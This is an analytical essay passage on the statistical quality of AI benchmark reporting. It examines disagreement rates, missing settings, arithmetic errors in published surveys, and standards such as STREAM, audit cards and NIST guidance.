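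For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so the figure describes researchers' habits better than system cards. Reporting it to a decimal place also overstates its precision, because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately across the questionnaire.

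*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly cautions that the 16% does not mean every reported difference is noise. A 20-point lead on 1,000 questions is about nine standard errors, even if no one reports the standard error.

### Seven per cent or fifty-two per cent

Outside checks are rare. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the *Evaluation Cards* survey, 98.2% have a score from only one party. For the rest, Reuel and colleagues give two rates of disagreement, one seven times the other.

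| What they counted | Disagreements | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with scores from several parties | about 65 | about 900 | 7.2% |
| Groups of scores from several organisations on the same measure | 94 | 181 | 51.9% |

The 181 groups can come from at most 181 pairs. So for at least 700 of the roughly 900 pairs, the survey had no two scores to compare and could not have recorded a disagreement, yet these pairs still count in the denominator of the 7.2%. About 65 pairs contain the 94 groups that disagree, and the 87 groups that agree can add at most 87 more. That makes at most 152 comparable pairs, of which at least 43% contain a disagreement. The share of groups that disagree, 51.9%, is the better measure of how often two organisations' scores conflict.

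But a conflict in this survey means only that the scores differ by more than 5% of the scale, or 5 points for a percentage. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold does not account for sampling error. Suppose two testers each run the same model once on a 30-problem contest, and that single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points about half the time. On a test with 500 questions of evenly spread difficulty, they would differ by that much about 5% of the time. The threshold also misses real differences on long tests, since a 3-point gap between single runs on 10,000 such questions is about five standard errors.

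Some conflicts may come from comparing different things. When Reuel and colleagues checked their software, they found that it matched model names correctly 98.3% of the time but benchmark names only 77.4% of the time. They warn that a wrong match can create a false disagreement. One of their examples is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on the benchmark MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may well have tested different models.

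The survey also gives inconsistent figures for its own size. The abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the main text gives 101,955 results and 12 interviews. An appendix gives 555 benchmark names before duplicates were removed and 635 after. The database was growing, so Reuel and colleagues probably updated some numbers and missed others. The two totals for results differ by 0.1%, which changes none of the findings.

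### What a missing setting is worth

A cue is evidence of weakness only to the extent that weak figures show it more often than sound ones. Suppose that half of all published figures are weak, meaning they would not hold up in a thorough test, and that 96.5% of all figures, including every weak one, lack a setting. Out of 1,000 figures, 500 are weak and 965 lack a setting, so 465 of the 500 sound figures lack one too.

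A reader who notices a missing setting should then raise the probability that the figure is weak from 50% to 500/965, or 51.8%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.08. The example assumes that every weak figure lacks the setting, so this is the largest rise possible from 50%. In general, a cue can't raise the probability above the starting value divided by the share of all figures that show the cue. If 84% of figures lack a statistical test, as in the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, noticing its absence can raise a probability of 50% to at most 60%.

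Finding a complete set of settings would be much more informative, because all 35 figures in the example with nothing missing are sound. Real developers can document a weak test thoroughly, but readers can still learn more from a rare disclosure than from a common omission.

Several missing settings are hardly stronger evidence than one. The temperature and the token limit are both present in at least 3.5% of entries, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if developers and database staff left them out independently. Whoever records one usually records the other, so a reader who treats the two gaps as separate evidence double-counts the same habit.

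An omission means more when it breaks a developer's own pattern. OpenAI published a pessimistic score for GPT-4.1 that counted the 23 omitted coding tasks as failures, but did not publish one for GPT-5. Few launch posts include such a score, so its absence elsewhere would mean little, but its absence for GPT-5 was a reason for readers to calculate it themselves.

### Cues that sound figures seldom produce

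Suppose instead that a cue appears in 20% of weak figures and 2% of sound ones. It is absent from most weak figures, but when it appears, the odds that the figure is weak rise tenfold. A reader who initially put the chance of weakness at 50% should move to 91%, and one who started at 10% should move to 53%. The result still depends on the initial estimate, and nobody has measured what share of developers' figures are weak.

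Impossible values come closest to this pattern. In the psychology articles that Brown and Heathers checked, all nine research teams who shared their data had made at least one real error. Those nine were not a random sample of flagged articles, because the auditors had asked only about the worst cases. Even if they had been, the Wilson interval for the share with a real error would extend down to about 70%. A real error can also leave an article's conclusion unchanged.

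*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI evaluation reports, contains such an error. It scores 20 reports by developers and outside testers from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of context, such as the testers' assumptions and conflicts of interest. The average given for assumptions is 0.56, which is impossible for 20 whole-number scores. The printed scores add up to 12, which gives 0.60. The table also gives an average of 1.25 for each of two reports by government AI institutes, but each report's nine scores add up to 11, which gives 1.22.

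Leaving the assumptions score for those two reports out of the calculation would explain all three numbers, because the average for assumptions is then 10/18, or 0.56, and the average for each of the two reports is 10/8, or 1.25. The researchers probably filled in the two scores after calculating the averages. The overall average is 0.86 either way. The name-matching rates in *Evaluation Cards* are also impossible as reported. Reuel and colleagues say they checked 200 names of each kind, which would make every rate a multiple of half a percentage point. They may have excluded some names they couldn't judge.

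A changed denominator is useful for a different reason: readers can often calculate how much it matters. Counting the 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's coding score could have lowered it by about three points at most or raised it by about one. In Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, five of 16 people said yes, but the count fell to zero after a follow-up with only those five. Both changes had a stated reason, but only the second changed the headline finding.

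An outside re-test is the most informative check because it brings new data. But about half of the comparable groups in *Evaluation Cards* disagree by more than 5 points, so a conflict alone doesn't prove much. A conflict is stronger evidence when the gap is many standard errors wide and the testers used the same settings.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe two conflicting results from tests with different settings. OpenAI's system card for o3 reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one right option. The test's maker, SecureBio, later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every right option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version had probably hidden an improvement in a dangerous ability. SecureBio published its recommended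 method only after the card came out, so OpenAI's use of the easier version does not prove that it picked the format for its reassuring result.

### Innocent reasons and the cost of openness

A launch table has little room for methods, and the missing detail may be in the system card or in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Haste is another common reason for omissions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers write their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and that several teams often run and review the tests under intense time pressure.

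Developers may also keep details secret for good reasons. A sample question about a pathogen could help someone misuse the pathogen, and a description of how testers got the most out of a model could help attackers or competitors. Cost also limits the size of the sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to weigh statistical power against their budget when choosing the number of questions and trials. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, says reports should be easy to write and should not require excessive computing.

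These reasons bear on whether a developer acted badly, but they don't make a figure more precise. A figure based on sixteen answers is just as imprecise if the developer had no time to collect more.

Counting visible flaws also penalizes the developers who disclose most. Suppose each published figure has a 2% chance of containing an honest mistake that outsiders can detect. A developer who publishes 50 detailed figures has a 64% chance of at least one such mistake, while one who publishes five has a 10% chance. The first developer looks more careless even though both work with equal care. For example, critics could object to Anthropic's follow-up with five employees only because the company had published the employees' first answers.

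The same problem affects surveys of reporting quality. Reed and colleagues chose three reports partly because they were among the most detailed. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or too little to compare, so they received no score. A fairer comparison would divide the number of errors by the number of figures that outsiders could check, and list the missing reports as missing.

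Reuel and colleagues give no grades because, they warn, developers may present thorough documentation as proof of a good test. Staufer and colleagues do score disclosure, and a report can earn full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed it and explaining why.

### What reporting standards ask for

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the accompanying code of practice requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means the test should measure what it is meant to measure, the result should carry over to real conditions, and someone else should be able to get it again. A developer would struggle to show reproducibility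 without recording the settings and the number of runs, but could give that record to a regulator without publishing it in a system card.

The International Network, whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, recommends a power analysis in its July 2026 guidance for outside testers. This analysis calculates how large a difference a test of a given length can detect. The Network also asks testers who adjust their prompts between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader with that record could count the attempts behind a best-of-k score.

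The guidance builds on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft recommends voluntary practices, and one of its three parts covers how to analyse and report results. In a companion report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. They tried the method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, and according to NIST, it often measures the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods.

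Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, a format that covers the circumstances of a test more than its statistics. The cards record who the testers were, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work. For technical details, Staufer and colleagues refer testers to guidance on each kind of test. The 20 reports averaged 0.35 out of 2 for describing access and 0.15 for describing how the testers were chosen and paid. Quality varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents scoring between 0.56 and 1.44.

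STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, makes the most specific demands about sample size. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, and its 28 criteria reflect advice from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. A report must give the number of questions the model answered and, if the developer used only part of a test, explain how that part was chosen. It must also include a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty, and full credit also requires the number of runs. If the report compares the model with people, it must give the number of participants. A developer who withholds a sensitive detail loses no credit if an independent party has seen it and vouches for it in the report.

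A report can meet the uncertainty criterion with an interval that is too narrow. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an invented model that averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. We would expect an interval of that width from the variation between the ten runs alone. On a 48-question test like the one in another of their examples, with each answer either right or wrong and difficulty evenly spread, accounting for the choice of questions would widen the margin from about 5 points to 9.

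Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard, so the results are a baseline, not a measure of later compliance. Of the 23 criteria in their overall tally, at least one report met 16 in full or in part, but a report generally met far fewer on any single test.

All three reports included a version of SecureBio's virology test. Only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but Google's left out the human scores that the other two included. Google's report also met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria on any test, while each of the others met 11 on at least one.
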